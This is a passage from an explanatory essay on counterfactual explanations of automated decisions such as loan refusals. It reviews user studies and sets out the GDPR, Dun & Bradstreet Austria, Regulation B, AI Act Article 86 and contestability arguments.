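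Eight interviews without a control group can't show how common these reactions are, and a clearer display might have prevented some of the confusion. The judges were also deciding about someone else, whereas an applicant who has been refused has more reason to care what would have changed the decision.

### How few methods have been tested

Keane and colleagues surveyed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations in 2021 and found that 36 included a study with people. Researchers had tested only 25 of the 100 methods surveyed on users, and only seven of the method papers compared one method with another. The survey's headline figure of 21% apparently comes from dividing the same 25 by all 117 papers. Many of the studies had too few participants or used unsuitable statistics.

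There seems to be no newer count on the same basis. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) notes that more well-designed studies had begun to appear. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) still calls user studies "surprisingly scarce", but bases this partly on the 2021 survey. Upadhyay and colleagues put the number of counterfactual algorithms at more than 350, so researchers would have had to test nearly 90 of them to keep the tested share at a quarter.

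Human studies are even rarer in explainable AI as a whole. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers by keyword and found 128 with a human study, or 0.7%. The search may have missed some, and the sample covers far more than counterfactuals, so the figure doesn't show a decline since 2021.

Some recent studies test the measures that developers use in place of human judgement. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people each rated 12 counterfactuals for qualities such as how satisfying they were, and the standard measures reflected these ratings poorly. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) studied 41 people in realistic credit scenarios over two days and proposed a measure based on which changes people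 find acceptable and how much weight they give each.

### Are they easy to digest?

In the alien game, close to 90% of players agreed that they understood the feedback, but on average they classified only about three of the five plants correctly. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than supporters usually make. People find counterfactuals easy to follow and tend to like them, but a single one teaches them little about the model and can distract them from better options.

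One reply from supporters is that counterfactuals are meant to help a person contest or change a decision, so they should not be judged by how well people can predict the model's output on new cases. This is a reasonable answer to the house-price result, but not to the internship experiments, which tested the kind of advice that counterfactuals are supposed to provide.

Kuhl and colleagues attribute some earlier null results to passive experiments, in which people read one explanation after another with no goal of their own. Players in their own experiment improved over repeated rounds of action and feedback. But a loan applicant usually gets one letter and may wait months to try again, which is closer to the passive design.

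The most convincing reply is that researchers have mostly tested the simplest version, a single counterfactual that ignores the person's circumstances. The results for two counterfactuals support this, and the results for intervals support it more weakly. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred personalised plans and were more satisfied when they could state their preferences. It also warns that counterfactuals that don't suit a person's needs may be worse than feature-based explanations. Another option is to choose a better contrast, as in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), which compares a model's answer with the one a person would probably have given.

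None of these experiments involved people who were trying to overturn a real refusal. The nearest large field study, *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* by Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, covered more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Some received messages saying they could view their FICO score, a widely used American credit score, but none were given counterfactuals. The messages significantly reduced late payments and raised the borrowers' scores. Information about credit can therefore change what borrowers do, but there appears to be no comparable trial in which a lender gave some refused applicants a counterfactual and others a list of reasons, then recorded who got a loan and how long it took.

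## Counterfactual explanations in credit and data protection law

When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, they argued that European law did not oblige companies to explain individual automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage that guides interpretation. The binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. They also let people demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

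Wachter and colleagues thought that "meaningful information" meant a general description of the system, not the reasons for one person's result. They suggested that companies offer counterfactuals voluntarily, which would serve the regulation's aims without revealing how their models work.

Other scholars disagreed. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Goodman and Flaxman concluded in 2017 that the GDPR did create a right to explanation, and the debate continued for years. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, largely settled the debate on 27 February 2025.

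### A phone contract for €10 a month

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, but the company objected that this was a trade secret. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the earlier rating.

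An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The company disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court of Vienna asked an expert what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

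In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice found that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result, mainly so that they can express their point of view and contest the decision effectively. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from this duty.

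The Court then came close to recommending counterfactual explanations. It wrote that the Vienna court could, among other things, find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

This endorsement is limited, because the Court left the decision to the Vienna court and did not mention variations in its formal answer. It also considered only whether such information would be transparent and intelligible, and did not address whether it would be complete. The company must still explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used.

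If the invented lender operated in the EU, a letter stating only that the applicant needed an income of £45,000 might therefore fall short, because it doesn't mention that the lender also used her debt and her time in the job. A slightly longer letter could also describe the lender's rule by explaining that a higher income and more years in the job raise her score, that debt lowers it, and that the £45,000 figure assumes her present debt and two years in the job.

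A counterfactual alone would not have resolved the contradiction in CK's case either. The Court held that if the actual rating differed from the score the company sent her, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the actual rating. If CK had learned, for example, that she would have got the contract at a different address, she still would not have known why the company had produced two results.

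The Court also held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person who asked for the explanation may see. The GDPR therefore rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access in such cases. Counterfactuals reduce this conflict because a single one reveals little about a complex model, although a few hundred can be enough to copy it.

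The right applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. But the Court had already interpreted this condition broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) explains that the condition can be met when an agency calculates a score and another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract.

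### Principal reasons in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse credit to tell applicants why, or to tell them that they can ask. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) quotes the main conditions. The reasons must be specific, indicate the "principal reason(s)" and accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored".

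These reasons need not include any amounts. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to cite "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. If the lender uses a scoring system, the commentary allows it to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either all applicants or those who only just passed, and report the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. The commentary also accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results.

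Suppose all applicants to the invented lender have an average income of £40,000, debt of £10,000 and seven years in the job. Those who only just passed average £40,000, £8,000 and four years. The refused applicant's points differ from these averages as follows:

| Compared with | Income | Debt | Years in job | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.8 | +0.2 | −1.0 | Time in job |
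| Applicants who only just passed | −0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | Income |

The closest counterfactual by scaled Manhattan distance changes only her income. But if the lender compares her with all applicants, its main reason for refusing her is her short time in the job. If she takes this as advice and stays until she reaches the average of seven years, her score will be −0.2 and the lender will still refuse her, because the average applicant's position has no fixed relation to the decision boundary.

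Comparing her with applicants who only just passed takes the boundary into account, and the gaps add up to exactly the 1.2 points she lacks. But those applicants typically differ from her in both income and time in the job, whereas the counterfactual reaches the boundary by raising income alone. A lender therefore can't assume that a counterfactual will identify the principal reasons Regulation B requires, though it could send her both the counterfactual and those reasons.

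The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for Regulation B, used to give lenders more detailed guidance on AI. It issued a circular on complex algorithms in 2022. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not "specifically and accurately" match the real ones.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB did not question the content of any of them. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to the notice as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. In a July 2026 trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On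 Adverse Action Notices*, Andrew Liput reports that the CFPB issued a new circular on complex algorithms in May 2026. There seems to be no official record of it, and his description resembles the 2022 circular, so he may have meant that one.

Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, because this duty comes from the statute and the regulation, not the circulars. A revision of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns these reasons. One change removed the test for disparate impact, which covers rules that seem neutral but disadvantage a protected group. Treating an applicant worse because of their race or sex is a different kind of discrimination and remains illegal. A counterfactual that changes only that characteristic is evidence of it.

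### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

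Article 86 applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. A counterfactual could explain one of the decision's main elements, such as the income the model required, but not the role the model played. If an employee at the invented lender can overrule the model, the £45,000 figure shows what the model would have decided, but not what the employee would have decided.

It is less clear when this right begins. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU adopted amendments on 29 June that postponed some obligations. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so, read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue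 that Article 86 has no practical effect until December 2027.

For consumer loans, this may not matter much. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and Górski argues that credit scoring falls under the Consumer Credit Directive instead. Under Article 18(8) of that directive, consumers can ask for a clear explanation of an assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic and its effect on the decision. They can also express their point of view and request a review. These rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

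Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, but the words "to the extent" suggest a narrower exception. The directive protects consumers, so Article 86 might still help a sole trader who wants to know why a bank refused her a business loan.

### Does an explanation enable a challenge?

Górski warns that technical explanations can create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with the law but their customers learn nothing useful. He compares such explanations to a description of a judge's brain activity, whereas we expect judges to justify their rulings with facts, legal provisions and arguments. A Polish court that relies on an expert can't just state that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

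Górski's objection applies only partly to counterfactuals. He mentions LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM as confusing to users, and these methods highlight the inputs that mattered most. An applicant can more easily understand that she needed an income of £45,000. But the figure doesn't justify the requirement, and under his standard the lender would also have to explain why it considers her income and time in the job relevant.

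Freiesleben, Meding and König make a more precise objection in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose a lender refuses someone with an income of £44,500 and tells her that £45,000 would have been enough. She replies that two such similar people should receive the same decision. If she is right, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the person with £45,000. Freiesleben, Meding and König prove that a close counterfactual shows at most that there is an error in the decision about her or someone similar. It doesn't show even that much if similar people should sometimes receive different decisions. For example, a lender can rightly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only the 18-year-old is old enough to sign a loan contract.

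They identify three kinds of evidence that would give a company good reason to reverse a decision: evidence that it used incorrect data, that it ignored relevant facts about the person, or that equally good models disagree about her. If four of ten such models approve an applicant and six refuse her, at least four are wrong. A company that chose one of the ten at random would therefore have at least a 40% chance of misjudging her.

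Freiesleben, Meding and König argue that the GDPR may entitle people to all three kinds of evidence, and that standard explanations alone should not count as adequate compliance. The Court of Justice did not go that far. It accepted that information about variations might be enough, but it also tied the right to explanation to people's ability to contest decisions effectively. Someone whose counterfactual gives her no grounds for a challenge could use that reasoning to ask for more information.

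Counterfactuals can also vary too much between similar people. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten methods from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and stability. DiCE, which searches for several counterfactuals at once, scored 5 for including only features that influence the output, but 1 for stability, compared with 4 for SHAP, because similar inputs can produce very different explanations. The scores are expert judgements based on the literature, not measurements, and the paper does not treat them as proof of legal compliance.

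The case for counterfactuals is stronger if a challenge only has to trigger a review. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and adopt the lower standard. A rejected job applicant meets it if he can show that the model would have offered him an interview had he been white. They argue that he should be able to rely on this even if another counterfactual, such as having one more year of experience, involves a smaller change.

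A counterfactual can also help someone argue that a generally accurate model is wrong about him. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan named Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat. The model has presumably learned that vegans often lack iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so he can explain why this pattern doesn't apply to him. But he needs a fair amount of medical knowledge to make the argument.

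People also need to receive the right counterfactual, and a company has little reason to volunteer one that helps them complain. Checking one protected characteristic at a time may not be enough. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Two yes/no characteristics give three combinations of changes to test, and five give 31. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers with legal and technical knowledge help people decide what to test.

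A counterfactual exposes an error in the data only if it happens to involve the incorrect entry, so they recommend simply showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct. The GDPR already gives people a right of access to their data, which the Court of Justice treated as separate from the right to an explanation. Colorado will introduce a similar safeguard on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct any inaccuracies.
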